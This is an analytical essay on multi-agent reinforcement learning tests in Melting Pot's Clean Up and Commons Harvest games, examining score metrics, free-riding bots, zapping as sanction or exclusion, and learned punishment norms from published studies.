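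Sustainability is a suitable measure for Commons Harvest, where apples are on the board from the start. If the players harvest at a steady rate for 1,000 steps, sustainability is about 500. If they strip the map at a steady rate by step 300, it is about 150. In the original Clean Up, where nothing grows until somebody cleans, neglecting the river can raise sustainability. A group that ignores the river until just before step 600 and then harvests steadily would score about 800, far higher than a group that cleaned from the beginning.

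Peace depends on what a zap does, which differs between versions of the game. If 20 zaps each remove a player for 50 steps, the players lose 1,000 steps in total, and peace in a seven-player episode falls from 7 to 6. With the 4-step removal in the port of Commons Harvest, the same 20 zaps would reduce it only to 6.92. If the beam fined players but left them on the board, peace would stay at 7 however often players fired.

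A group can have low peace and still harvest well. In the training runs by Perolat and colleagues, agents that had learned to strip the map went on to zap each other, at first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels. Each zap removed a harvester for 25 steps, which gave the apples time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. The zapping isn't evidence that the agents were punishing greed, because removing any rival leaves more apples for the shooter. The peace metric also doesn't show who zapped whom, so it can't replace the separate counts of zaps.

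Melting Pot has its own version of the equality formula, which Leibo and colleagues apply only to the bots. With b bots, it is:

Q = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺| / (2b Σ rᵢ⁺)

The plus sign means that a negative return counts as zero. Suppose three bots eat 200, 100 and 60 apples. The pairwise differences are 100, 140 and 40, which add up to 280, or 560 when every pair counts twice. Equality among the bots is then 1 − 560 / (2 × 3 × 360), or about 0.74.

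Leibo and colleagues write that Q is 0 when only one bot has a positive return, but their formula gives 1/b. If one bot eats all 360 apples and the other two eat none, Q is one-third. More importantly for free-rider tests, Q is 1 in both case A and case B because the three bots do equally well. Q compares the bots' returns with each other, not with those of the focal agents. Leibo and colleagues calculated it only for scenarios where the focal agents were not in the majority, which excludes the Clean Up free-rider test.

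### Scores from 0 to 1

Melting Pot's rescaled scores add another difficulty when the exploiter does not set the top of the scale. In Clean Up's free-rider scenario, the exploiter did no better than chance (in the 2021 suite it collected nothing), so a score of 1 means only that a group was the best of those tested.

Suppose the random agent and the exploiter both earn 0 apples, and three trained groups earn 0, 10 and 30. The third group scores 1, which looks like mastery. If a better exploiter earned 150, the third group would score only 0.2. The score also depends on which other groups are compared. If a fourth group earned 60, the third group's score would drop to 0.5 even though its agents behaved the same.

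Averaging across scenarios carries the problem into the overall score, because a score of 1 against a failed exploiter counts as much as a score of 1 against a strong one. Agapiou and colleagues report the same fault in one of the Commons Harvest Closed scenarios, the one with two bots that zap but harvest sustainably. Raw returns avoid the problem, as long as readers also know what the agents earned in self-play.

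The 2023 contest used a different scale. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a score of 1 meant matching the best of the Melting Pot 2.0 baseline agents, so entries could score above 1 or below 0. The 26 submissions averaged about 1.2. If the worst baseline in a scenario earned nothing and the best earned 30 apples, a score of 1.2 would be 36 apples, which may still be far below what a cooperating group could get.

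Tešić and colleagues also examined whether high scores in the contest reflected an ability to cooperate. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 test scenarios with the abilities it called for, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. For each submission, Tešić and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one per ability. Each number is the estimated probability that the submission has the ability if the scenario calls for it, and otherwise the submission's base rate of success when a demand is absent.

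The high-scoring submissions had higher base rates, but some of the low-scoring ones did better on reciprocity and on following conventions. The winning entry used a hand-written policy for each game. A high contest score is therefore weak evidence that agents cooperate well.

The method is limited because it uses only scores and scenario labels, not the agents' behavior. "Teaching" and "sanctioning" applied to exactly the same scenarios, as did "ostracism" and "time pressure", so the model could not separate the labels within each pair. A submission that did well in the scenarios labeled "ostracism" and "time pressure" might have been shutting out free-riders, or it might just have been fast.

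## Continuing to clean when others never do

Clean Up scenario 1 is the most direct test of whether trained agents keep contributing when others don't. Four focal agents share the river and the orchard with three bots that eat apples and never clean. Leibo and colleagues introduced the scenario in 2021 and expected it to detect groups in which a few particular agents do all the cleaning. In the 2022 version, Agapiou and colleagues ask whether cooperation among the four breaks down. They suggest that a good strategy is for all four to clean at the same time, so that apples grow too fast for the three bots to finish them before the cleaners get back.

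### Why all four should clean

The plan works only if apples grow faster than three bots can eat them. Suppose the orchard has 100 apple sites and grows at the default rates of the meltingpot-pz port. With a clean river, each empty site has a 0.05 chance per step of producing an apple, so a stripped orchard produces about 5 apples per step. A player can enter only one new cell per step, so three bots eat at most 3 apples per step. Apples therefore build up until about 40 are on the trees, when the 60 empty sites produce only the 3 per step that the bots can eat.

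If a fifth of the river is dirty, a stripped orchard produces only 2.5 apples per step, and the bots can eat every one. In this example, the river has to be less than 16% dirty for the orchard to produce more apples than the bots can eat. Real bots have to turn and walk between apples, which gives the cleaners more leeway. But when nobody cleans the river, about one more patch gets dirty every two steps, so a clean river of 200 patches would be 16% dirty in about 64 steps. The four agents would have to harvest quickly and then go back to cleaning.

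According to Agapiou and colleagues, two cleaners are enough for the best rate of apple growth, so it isn't obvious why all four focal agents should clean. Two could clean all the time while the other two eat. If the five players in the orchard got equal shares, the two focal eaters would collect 40% of the apples. If all four clean and return together, they are four of the seven players and can expect 57% while they are in the orchard, but they collect nothing while they are away. If the bots ate each apple as soon as it grew, the four would need to spend 70% of the episode in the orchard just to match the 40%. Cleaning together does better when uneaten apples have built up by the time they return, and four cleaners also finish sooner than two.

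### The 2021 scores

Leibo and colleagues tested groups trained with three learning algorithms: A3C, a standard baseline; V-MPO, which had done well on single-player tasks; and OPRE, designed for games with several players. Each algorithm had a self-interested and a prosocial version. The scores below are the average number of apples per focal agent. They come from one training run per version and from tests with bots that the 2022 suite replaced, so they are mainly of historical interest.

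| Test | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Prosocial A3C | Prosocial OPRE | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no bots | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 72.8 | 188.6 | – |
| 0: four altruists | 91.5 | 330.6 | 280.5 | 380.3 | 290.7 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| **1: three free-riders** | **0.0** | **0.0** | **0.0** | **3.5** | **18.7** | **28.4** | **0.0** |
| 2: four turn-takers, cleaning first | 39.2 | 181.3 | 137.7 | 156.8 | 122.5 | 185.1 | 385.9 |
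| 3: four turn-takers, eating first | 28.8 | 126.0 | 93.9 | 113.6 | 90.1 | 159.3 | 225.6 |
| 4: one reciprocator | 35.7 | 76.8 | 65.8 | 144.9 | 124.9 | 250.5 | 160.3 |
| 5: two suspicious reciprocators | 53.5 | 134.4 | 81.8 | 194.4 | 150.6 | 271.7 | 256.1 |
| Seven copies of one agent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 20.9 | 16.7 | 13.5 | – |

The self-interested groups scored 0.0 both with the free-riders and among themselves. They had no working orchard for the bots to damage, so these scores are not evidence for or against robustness to free-riding. The agents could harvest apples but did no useful cleaning of their own. Self-interested OPRE agents averaged 331 apples when four altruists cleaned for them.

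Selfishness is only part of the explanation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the same game in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* and found that cleaning is also very hard to discover. They report that at the default settings, pollution builds up faster than one agent can remove it, so at least two have to clean together to bring it down. A lone cleaner therefore can't restart a stopped orchard, even though the rules make it look possible. Two agents still acting at random would have to fire at the river at the same time for many steps before either saw an apple.

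Willis and colleagues avoided this by starting with one player, in a game where apples and pollution both grew at a seventh of the usual rate, and then adding players one at a time. Their agents learned to clean even though each was rewarded only for its own apples. In one recorded run with seven players, three cleaned at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared, and returned only once the river was too dirty for apples to grow. Self-interested agents can therefore keep apples growing, though not very well, and the zeros from 2021 partly reflect how those agents were trained.

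The exploiter's 0.0 may have the same explanation, since only four of the players in its training episodes could clean. All three prosocial groups did better than the exploiter, even though they had never played with the bots before.

The prosocial groups scored far lower with the bots than in self-play, with drops of 91% (A3C), 74% (OPRE) and 85% (V-MPO). The drops could come from a shortage of cleaners, from the bots eating apples, or from focal agents behaving differently around the bots, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

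In self-play, the seven prosocial V-MPO agents together collected about 1,320 apples per episode. Alongside the free-riders, the four focal agents together collected 114. If the orchard stayed as productive as in self-play, each bot must have eaten about 400. That is a lot, but it is possible, since exploiters visiting the altruists averaged 723. It is equally possible that the orchard mostly failed and the bots ate very little. The bots' returns would show which happened, but Leibo and colleagues reported those only for scenarios in which focal agents weren't the majority.

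A change in behavior is even harder to detect, because agents that change and agents that don't would both score badly if the bots ate most of the apples. Some agents may have learned to go to the river when they see others there, and they would clean less next to three players that never go. Others may clean whenever they see dirt, and they would carry on as in training.

The 2022 Clean Up results, which Agapiou and colleagues present as normalised averages and learning curves, followed the same pattern. Only the prosocial agents clearly beat random play, and the exploiter failed again in scenario 1.

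### Relying on particular cleaners

The best evidence about the shortage of cleaners comes from a test without free-riders, in which Leibo and colleagues filled all seven places with copies of a single agent. The prosocial V-MPO score dropped from 188.6 to 13.5, which is lower than its score of 28.4 with three free-riders. Prosocial OPRE had similar scores in the two tests, 16.7 with copies and 18.7 with free-riders.

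A division of labour would produce this pattern. Seven copies of an eater would have nothing to eat because none of them cleans, and seven copies of a full-time cleaner would leave the apples unharvested. The group needs both roles to succeed, and it fails when one is missing because no member can take over that job.

Scenario 1 also breaks up the mixture, because it draws the focal agents at random. With two dedicated cleaners among the seven agents, 26% of draws include no cleaner and another 42% include exactly one. If it takes two cleaners to bring pollution down, the orchard would fail in 68% of episodes, even if the three bots stood still and ate nothing.

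Seven copies may also score low because agents with identical policies all decide to clean at the same moment and then all leave together, although each can do both jobs. Records of who cleaned in self-play would show which explanation is right. Either way, a large part of the fall for V-MPO and OPRE may have little to do with free-riding.

Prosocial A3C still collected 20.9 apples, down from 36.9, when one agent filled every place, so at least some of its members could both clean and eat. With the free-riding bots it got only 3.5. It was the weakest group in self-play and probably the least specialised, and the bots seem more responsible for its low score than for any other group's.

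Leibo and colleagues say that division of labour works best in Melting Pot when agents take on roles during the episode, in response to what the others are doing, and when several members can fill each role. The self-interested agents that Willis and colleagues trained behave a little like this, since they return to the river when the apples stop growing, regardless of who was supposed to be cleaning. But only three of those seven agents cleaned at the start of the recorded episode, so an unlucky draw could hurt that group too.

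### Bots that clean too

In scenario 1, the bots never clean, whatever the focal agents do. The same groups scored far higher in the turn-taking and reciprocator scenarios, where the bots do clean. All three prosocial groups even did better with reciprocators than among themselves.

Some of that improvement comes from the way the score is calculated. In scenario 5, prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 271.7 apples, compared with 188.6 in self-play. But the five focal agents collected about 1,360 apples in total, hardly more than the 1,320 that seven agents collected in self-play. The self-play average included two more players, who weren't eating when they were at the river. Prosocial A3C's total did rise, from 258 apples for the full group of seven to 869 for the six focal agents in scenario 4.

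Only the reciprocators respond to what the focal agents do. The turn-takers keep to a fixed schedule. Cleaning while the turn-takers eat is still worthwhile because it keeps apples growing through the whole episode, but it doesn't make these bots clean more.

OPRE's scores reflect this difference. Its self-interested version beat its prosocial version in all three scenarios where the bots clean regardless: 331 to 291 with the altruists, 181 to 123 with turn-takers that clean first, and 126 to 90 with those that eat first. In the two reciprocator scenarios, where the bots clean only if others do, the prosocial version won by 125 to 77 and 151 to 134. Each version was trained only once, so this could be luck. For the other two algorithms, the prosocial version won in every scenario. One had its largest margins with the reciprocators, while A3C had its largest with several kinds of bot.

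Even the self-interested groups got some apples with a single reciprocator bot, between 36 and 77 each. This is odd because these groups had produced nothing on their own, and the bot is supposed to clean only if another player does. Perhaps their members fired the cleaning beam just often enough to trigger the bot, or perhaps the bot didn't follow its rule strictly. So a moderate score in these scenarios doesn't prove that the focal agents clean reliably.

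The turn-takers that eat first were meant to catch agents that stop cooperating for good after one bad experience. Every group scored lower with them than with the turn-takers that clean first, but this is more likely because the bots do no cleaning for the first quarter of the episode than because agents stopped cooperating. The self-interested groups, which had no cooperation to withdraw, scored 27 to 32% lower, about the same drop as for prosocial A3C and OPRE. The exploiter, which had trained with these same bots, scored 42% lower. Prosocial V-MPO scored only 14% lower, as one would expect if its agents cleaned during the first quarter.

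Reciprocators can also make it a mistake to avoid wasted effort. Scenario 6 of the 2021 suite has one suspicious reciprocator, a bot that cleans only while at least two others do. The river needs only two cleaners, so when two focal agents and the bot are all cleaning, an agent that has learned to avoid wasted effort would go back to the orchard. The bot would then see only one other cleaner and leave too, reducing the number at the river from three to one. The best available arrangement is for two focal agents to keep cleaning alongside the bot, even though this is one more cleaner than the river needs. In scenario 1, no bot cleans in the first place, so an agent that leaves the river doesn't cause a bot to leave.

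### What newer work has measured

Recent work on faster versions of Clean Up has mostly measured other things. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues report training agents at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's baselines, on a machine with 14 processors and one graphics card. They note that the original setup called for more than 1,000 processors. Besides the agents' returns, they count how many river tiles the agents clean, because return alone doesn't capture how cooperative a group is. They compare agents trained on their own reward, on a common reward, and on mixtures of the two. These measurements describe what agents learn to do with each other, as does the self-play row in the 2021 table.

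The closest thing to scenario 1 in this work is the Schelling diagram, a payoff plot that Hughes and colleagues used to show that Clean Up is a social dilemma, as did Guo and colleagues. Willis and colleagues made one for Clean Up by mixing two kinds of trained agents and running 225 episodes for each mixture. One mixture had four cooperators and three defectors, the same numbers as scenario 1, but these defectors were self-interested agents that also clean, only waiting until the river is dirtier, so they free-ride much less than bots that never clean. The total harvest jumped between one cooperator and two, which fits the finding that a single cleaner can't reduce the pollution.

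Willis and colleagues' best seven-player groups collected 4,613 apples in 2,000 steps, or about 330 per agent per 1,000 steps. Prosocial V-MPO, the strongest of the 2021 groups, collected 189 in self-play. The comparison is rough because the algorithms and training differ, but even this group was probably harvesting well below the orchard's potential before free-riders were introduced.

### Success or exploitation

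Suppose four agents keep cleaning and collect 28 apples each while the bots collect ten times as many. Researchers describe this kind of outcome both as a success and as exploitation. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues credit the one cooperative agent in their mixed team with sustaining the public good, but they also write that even the strongest model ends up depleting the resource "or being exploited by others".

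The argument for calling it success starts from the group's return. Willis and colleagues make this part of their definition of a social dilemma. If U is the total reward of all the players, then for every player and whatever the others are doing,

U(this player cooperates) > U(this player defects)

On that definition, a player who cleans makes the group better off even when the others are free-riders, because the bots' apples count as much as anyone's. Cleaning in scenario 1 is only partly a sacrifice, since the focal agents eat some of the apples it makes possible. The prosocial groups got between 3.5 and 28.4 apples each, while the exploiter, which was trained to act in its own interest among these same bots, got none.

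The argument for calling it exploitation is that unconditional cleaning gives other players no reason to help. If those players can learn, or can copy whoever earns most, the cleaners end up with more free-riders around them than they started with.

Willis and colleagues measured how strong the temptation is. They let agents trade shares of their rewards, so that each keeps a fraction s of what it earns and splits the rest equally among the other six. In Clean Up, the groups reached their best results only when s had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.29. At s = 0.25, an agent gets an eighth of the reward for every apple that another player eats. If one agent cleans full-time and the other six eat 100 apples each, the cleaner receives 75 and each eater 87.5, so cleaning is nearly as rewarding as eating. In their recorded run, a full-time cleaner appeared only after the agents began to share. Free-riding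 bots share nothing, so if three of the six eaters were bots, the cleaner would receive 37.5 for the same work.

Melting Pot's score reflects neither view, because it averages only the focal agents' apples and leaves out the bots'. If the four focal agents earn 30 each, the score is 30 whether the bots earn 300 each or nothing. Someone who cares about the total would much prefer the first outcome, and someone who objects to exploitation would prefer the second. The score also doesn't measure how evenly the focal agents share their apples. If two of them only cleaned and ate nothing while the other two took 60 each, the score would still be 30, even though the cleaners would be supporting two teammates as well as the bots.

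For scenario 1 as it stands, the case for continuing to clean is stronger. The incentive argument applies to players who adjust their behaviour, and the three bots can't learn to contribute. If the focal agents stopped cleaning, they would lose whatever apples they were still getting. The free-riders' share is a reason to look for ways of keeping them off the apples, such as zapping them, but not a reason to stop cleaning.

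Testing that argument would require a bot that cleans only when nobody else will. The self-interested agents in the recorded run by Willis and colleagues come close, because they leave the river when apples appear and return when the apples run out. If another agent always cleaned, such a bot might never need to return, and that agent could do better by waiting for the bot to take a turn. None of the Clean Up bots in the 2022 suite (altruists, free-riders, turn-takers and reciprocators) would clean more because a focal agent had stopped.

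## Zapping free-riders and keeping them out

Agents that keep cleaning in Clean Up would eat more if they could keep free-riders off the apples, which they can only do by zapping them. In Commons Harvest, two of the maps also have walls, which make it easier to keep a player out. But trained agents zap each other for many reasons, so a group that zaps a lot may not be responding to free-riding.

### Sanctions and their lookalikes

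A zap is a sanction only if the agent fires because of what the target did. Three other habits look much the same on a recording:

- **Competition for apples:** the agent shoots whoever is about to take an apple it wants.
- **Defence of territory:** it shoots whoever enters an area it controls.
- **Indiscriminate zapping:** it shoots whoever is in range.

Evaluators could tell these apart by staging three situations and comparing how often the agent fires in each.

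| Reason for zapping | A known free-rider passes by, outside the agent's territory and with no apples near | A cleaner heads for the apple the agent wants, outside its territory | A restrained harvester enters the agent's territory but is not yet near an apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | Fires | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Competition | Holds fire | Fires | Holds fire |
| Territory | Holds fire | Holds fire | Fires |
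| Indiscriminate | Fires | Fires | Fires |

Any two rows differ in at least one column. Real agents may have mixed habits, so the evidence would be a difference in rates.

Zap rates should account for how often the agent could have fired, because it has more chances to zap a player that stays nearby. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) count a "sanctioning opportunity" whenever another player is in range and the agent's beam is ready. Dividing the agent's zaps at a given kind of player by its opportunities to zap that kind gives the rate at which it chooses to do so.

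### Removing a bot without deterring it

Punishment can reduce free-riding by deterring free-riders or by removing them. To deter a free-rider, a zap has to deprive it of something it was trying to get. The free-rider then has to connect that loss with its free-riding, not just with standing too close to the shooter, and change its behaviour.

Agents that are still learning can take all of these steps. Each zap leaves them with fewer apples, and over many episodes they become less likely to do whatever tends to get them zapped. A bot with a fixed policy can't take the last step, so it gets fewer apples when zapped but doesn't become more likely to clean.

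A bot can still react during an episode in ways it learned before the test. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the zapping bots on the Open map of Commons Harvest are practised at dodging the beam. An agent that zaps at them may drive them to another patch, where they will over-harvest as before.

Tests with fixed bots therefore measure how well agents remove free-riders, but not whether they would reform them. A group gets no credit if its zaps would soon turn a learning free-rider into a cleaner, while a group that shoots everyone who comes near its apples may score well. If the focal agents learned in training that a few zaps were enough to make a teammate cooperate, they will be wrong about these bots, because each zap removes a bot only for a fixed time.

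### How much removal costs

In Clean Up, a hit removes a player for 50 steps. Keeping one free-riding bot out for a whole 1,000-step episode therefore takes 20 hits, and keeping out all three takes 60. Zapping takes time the agents could have spent cleaning or eating.

The four focal agents have 4,000 steps between them. If each hit takes 10 steps of walking, turning and aiming, 60 hits use 600 steps, or 15% of the total. Two full-time cleaners use another 2,000, which leaves 1,400 for eating. If each hit takes 25 steps, only 500 are left for eating.

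These figures assume that the agents hit each bot the moment it returns. If they need 25 steps to find and hit it, the bot is away for 50 of every 75 steps. The agents then need about 13 hits per bot instead of 20, but each bot can eat for a third of the episode.

The amount of zapping needed to keep a bot out also depends on the version of the game. Keeping one bot out for 1,000 steps takes 40 hits with the 25-step removal that Perolat and colleagues used in Commons Harvest, and 250 with the 4-step removal in the meltingpot-pz port. In another Melting Pot game, *Territory: Open*, one hit removes a player permanently. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest shooting a disruptive visitor there early in the episode.

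### Leaving the zapping to others

Removing a free-rider may help the group but hurt the agent that does it. Suppose a bot in Clean Up eats 0.3 apples per step. A hit that removes it for 50 steps leaves 15 apples for the other players. If the six of them eat all 15 and share them equally, each gets 2.5. But the shooter could have eaten 3 apples at the same rate in the 10 steps it spent on the hit, so it ends up half an apple worse off. Its three teammates gain 7.5 apples between them and the two other bots gain 5, without spending any steps on the hit.

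Each agent would therefore prefer that a teammate do the zapping. Leaving the punishing to others is called *second-order free-riding*. An agent that regularly cleans the river can still be a second-order free-rider if it leaves the zapping to others, because keeping free-riders out is also a public good.

A group could get round this problem if one member happened to learn to zap free-riders, but the group would then depend on that member. If only one of seven trained agents zaps free-riders, a random draw of four leaves that agent out 54% of the time.

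The problem disappears if an agent gains more from zapping than it loses. In Commons Harvest, agents readily zap rivals to drive them away from a patch and eat the apples themselves, not to punish them.

### Guarding a territory

Perolat and colleagues gave neither the shooter nor its target any direct reward or penalty for a zap. Their agents soon learned not to fire, and started again only once apples became scarce.

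To see how zapping affects the agent that uses it, the researchers trained twelve agents together and let only one of them zap. That agent learned to hold a territory. It moved around a smaller part of the map than the other eleven and collected more apples. It usually kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory, while the others generally stripped the rest of the map.

This is exclusion, not sanctioning, but it still encouraged restraint. An apple left on the tree is worth little to an agent if anyone can take it, but the owner of a territory can expect to eat the apples that grow back around it. The zapping gave the eleven outsiders no such reason to hold back.

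Perolat and colleagues then compared agents that zap with agents that don't, in groups with different numbers of each. After 3,000 training episodes, the zappers earned more in every mix, so any agent would do better by zapping, and in equilibrium they all do. But the group's average return was highest when seven players did not zap. The incentives led to too much zapping because the shooter kept much of the benefit, whereas second-order free-riding leads to too little punishment.

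The layout of the map affects who gets that benefit. On four maps where every agent could zap, Perolat and colleagues found that inequality rose as it became easier to keep others out. On a map where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to exclude the others took a large share of the apples, but the others eventually caught up. On a similar map where one region grew apples faster, the others never caught up. With extra entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

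Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that Melting Pot's main score doesn't account for this inequality. They note that agents could in principle take turns in a room and harvest just as much, but this would require a lot of trust, and they have never seen agents learn to do this on their own.

### Scores on the Closed map

The Closed map has single-entrance rooms, so it should suit agents that can guard a territory. Leibo and colleagues tested the same six versions of their algorithms on this map as in Clean Up. The map had 16 players in the 2021 suite. Scores are the average number of apples per focal agent.

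| Test | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Prosocial A3C | Prosocial OPRE | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no bots | 50.6 | 52.9 | 99.4 | 16.8 | 27.6 | 26.1 | – |
| 0: 14 focal agents, 2 bots | 48.3 | 47.6 | 96.8 | 13.3 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
| 1: 10 focal agents, 6 bots | 42.5 | 37.0 | 91.4 | 8.0 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| 2: 4 focal agents, 12 bots | 44.0 | 34.4 | 81.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

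Self-interested V-MPO agents lost only 3% of their self-play score with two bots and 8% with six. The bots in these tests mostly harvest sustainably once they hold a room, so the scores measure how well the focal agents compete for rooms rather than how well they resist free-riders. The focal agents had plenty of practice at competing, because their teammates in training competed for the same rooms.

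The prosocial agents, which shared their rewards in training, had much less reason to learn to zap free-riders. They scored lower than the self-interested agents in self-play, and with twelve bots they lost between 82% and 91% of that score.

The ranking was reversed in Clean Up, and none of the six versions did well at both games. The algorithms that produced good guards produced no useful cleaners, and a group may need both to survive free-riders in Clean Up.

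The 2022 suite has a better test of exclusion, with bots that over-harvest but never zap. In one scenario, each of the two focal agents starts inside a room, and five bots try to get in. Agapiou and colleagues consider these bots fairly easy to block if an agent sees them coming. Another scenario has two bots and five focal agents, three of which start outside the rooms. Those three probably do zap, so they may be more dangerous intruders than the bots. A good score there would therefore be weak evidence of how the agents inside treat free-riders in particular.

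### Scores on the Partnership map

The 2021 tests on the Partnership map, where guarding a room takes two agents, included bots that over-harvested and zapped often. The self-interested agents and prosocial V-MPO still scored higher with these bots than without them.

| Test | A3C | V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no bots | 19.5 | 21.1 | 45.3 | – |
| 3: 14 focal agents, 2 over-harvesting bots | 23.9 | 24.8 | 49.5 | 20.5 |
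| 4: 10 focal agents, 6 over-harvesting bots | 36.2 | 38.7 | 52.1 | 33.7 |
| 5: 4 focal agents, 12 over-harvesting bots | 71.6 | 102.4 | 52.6 | 224.4 |

The totals help to explain the rise. Sixteen self-interested A3C agents collected a total of 312 apples in self-play, while four of them placed among twelve bots collected 286. The four focal agents divided nearly the same harvest among fewer players, so the bots can't have reduced their harvest much.

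The agents may have kept the bots out, but the bots may also have kept each other out, since they zap frequently and a zapped player has to start again outside the rooms. We can't tell which happened from the returns, but records of who zapped whom would show it.

Leibo and colleagues expected four agents among twelve such bots to have no good options. They thought the four would usually be unable to form a partnership and should grab apples as fast as they could. The exploiter, which trained against these bots, did much better than expected. Its four copies collected about 900 apples, nearly three times what sixteen self-interested A3C agents collected in self-play. Most of those apples must have grown back during the episode, so at least some patches survived the over-harvesters.

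The prosocial agents suffered more from well-behaved bots. The prosocial V-MPO score fell from 45.3 in self-play to 25.6 with four bots that guard one entrance and harvest sustainably, 12.5 with eight and 4.6 with twelve. These bots were meant to be good partners for any agent that got into a room with them, but an agent that stayed outside gained little from their sustainable harvesting.

### Learning whom to punish

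None of these agents had any incentive to punish free-riding as such. Vinitsky and colleagues tried to supply one, and they wanted groups to develop *social norms* (shared patterns of approval and disapproval) without being told what those norms should be.

In their set-up, every sanctioning opportunity is public. All the agents learn what the potential shooter saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a separate network that looks at a scene and predicts whether members of the group would zap the player in it. The agent then receives an extra reward during training:

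- +α if it zaps and its classifier puts the probability of a zap at 0.5 or more.
- −β if it zaps and the classifier puts it below 0.5.
- 0 if it doesn't zap.

The extra reward makes punishing with the group worthwhile for the individual, which reduces the temptation to leave punishment to others. Some temptation remains, because an agent that never fires misses only the bonus. In most of the experiments, the penalty β for firing at the wrong player was twice the bonus α for firing at the right one.

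Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. One is a variant of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if the group cleans more of one kind than the other, so the players have to agree on which kind to clean as well as find enough cleaners. The other game, *Allelopathic Harvest*, has sixteen players and berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group gains by replanting most of the map in one colour. Half the players prefer red berries and half green, and all would rather eat than plant.

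Free-riders are easy to spot in both games because a player takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and may turn grey when it eats. The zap also differs from the usual one. The first hit freezes a player for 25 steps and marks it. If the player is hit again while the mark is visible, it loses 10 points and leaves the game for 25 steps. The mark fades after 50 steps without a hit, so an isolated mistake need not lead to the heavier penalty.

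The researchers ran *Allelopathic Harvest* with 20 random seeds and the Clean Up variant with 10. In both games, groups with the classifier and its reward earned more than groups without them, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, the leading colour came to cover more than half of the berry sites on average. The number of zaps rose in the Clean Up variant and stayed about the same in *Allelopathic Harvest*. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, however, the classifier agents chose their targets better, punishing free-riders more heavily relative to players planting the leading colour.

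The norms were partly arbitrary. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no player prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and zap those who don't, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the extra reward reinforces the pattern. A norm may also begin as one of the lookalikes. The classifiers soon became accurate from a single image, and Vinitsky and colleagues think they may have started with a rule as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry.

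They also changed parts of the design in the Clean Up variant:

- When agents learned only from zaps they had seen themselves, they did worse than with public information but better than without a classifier.
- When the bonus and the penalty were both 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple, returns fell a little but stayed above those of ordinary agents.
- When the classifier went on learning throughout training, returns shot up early and then fell quickly. In the other experiments, the researchers had frozen it after 50 million steps.

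That fall may have happened because the classifier lost the ability to recognise free-riding once the group had suppressed it, which allowed free-riding to return. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish the cause, and they also suggest that random zaps at cooperators may have taught the classifier to recommend punishing cooperators.

Köster and colleagues (2022) used a hand-written classifier in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, and found that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and obey rules. One plausible reason is that more rules lead to more violations, which give agents more practice at punishing them.

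Neither study tested trained agents against free-riding bots added afterwards. Both studied groups whose members learn together, so punishment can deter free-riding. In the games used by Vinitsky and colleagues, a bot with a fixed policy would turn grey, and a group that had learned to zap grey players might well zap it. But the 10-point penalty would not change the bot's behaviour, so the focal agents would have to keep hitting it every 25 steps. They might continue even when it wasn't worth the effort, because training had rewarded them for every approved zap.

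### Punishing players that will clean later

A group that punishes readily can also drive away players that would have helped. In the 2022 Clean Up scenario where turn-takers eat first, three focal agents meet four bots that look just like free-riders until their first 200-step turn ends. Agents following a rule such as "zap grey players" could not tell turn-takers from free-riders, since a turn-taker is just as grey while it eats.

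Zapping the turn-takers early does little harm to the river. A bot hit before step 150 is back in time for its cleaning turn, assuming its schedule keeps running while it is away. A bot hit at step 190 is out until step 240, so the group loses 40 steps of cleaning. Each bot has two cleaning turns in a 1,000-step episode, so the group would lose 1,600 steps of cleaning if all four bots were kept out throughout. The three focal agents would have to land 80 hits to do that.

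Waiting to zap also lets free-riders eat more apples. If three bots are free-riders that each eat 0.3 apples per step, they will eat 180 apples while the focal agents wait 200 steps before zapping. An agent could mostly avoid both problems by responding to what a player is doing now. It would zap players that eat while the river is dirty, and stop when they start cleaning. Evaluators could check whether agents fail to do this by counting how often they zap turn-takers that are already at the river.

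It is even easier to accidentally stop reciprocators from cleaning. In one scenario, two focal agents join five bots that each clean only while at least three others do. When all five bots are cleaning the river, each has four others cleaning with it. If a focal agent zaps one bot, the remaining four still have three others each and continue, but if it zaps two, the remaining three have only two others each and all stop. Three agents would then have to clean before the bots started again, and there are only two focal agents.

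## Over-harvesting in turn and the loss of the resource

Agents that don't drive free-riders away may end up harvesting as heavily as the free-riders. In Commons Harvest, this can do permanent damage, because a patch never recovers once a player eats its last apple. But if trained agents strip more patches after greedy bots join the game, they aren't necessarily becoming greedier in response to the bots.

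Over-harvesting may have become an agent's best response to the bots. If a bot is about to eat an apple anyway, leaving the apple doesn't preserve it, so the agent may as well eat it and take the point. Perolat and colleagues give the general rule from economics that people keep harvesting as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than their gain from one more unit. Greedy bots reduce the damage an agent adds by eating, because they would soon have done the same damage themselves.

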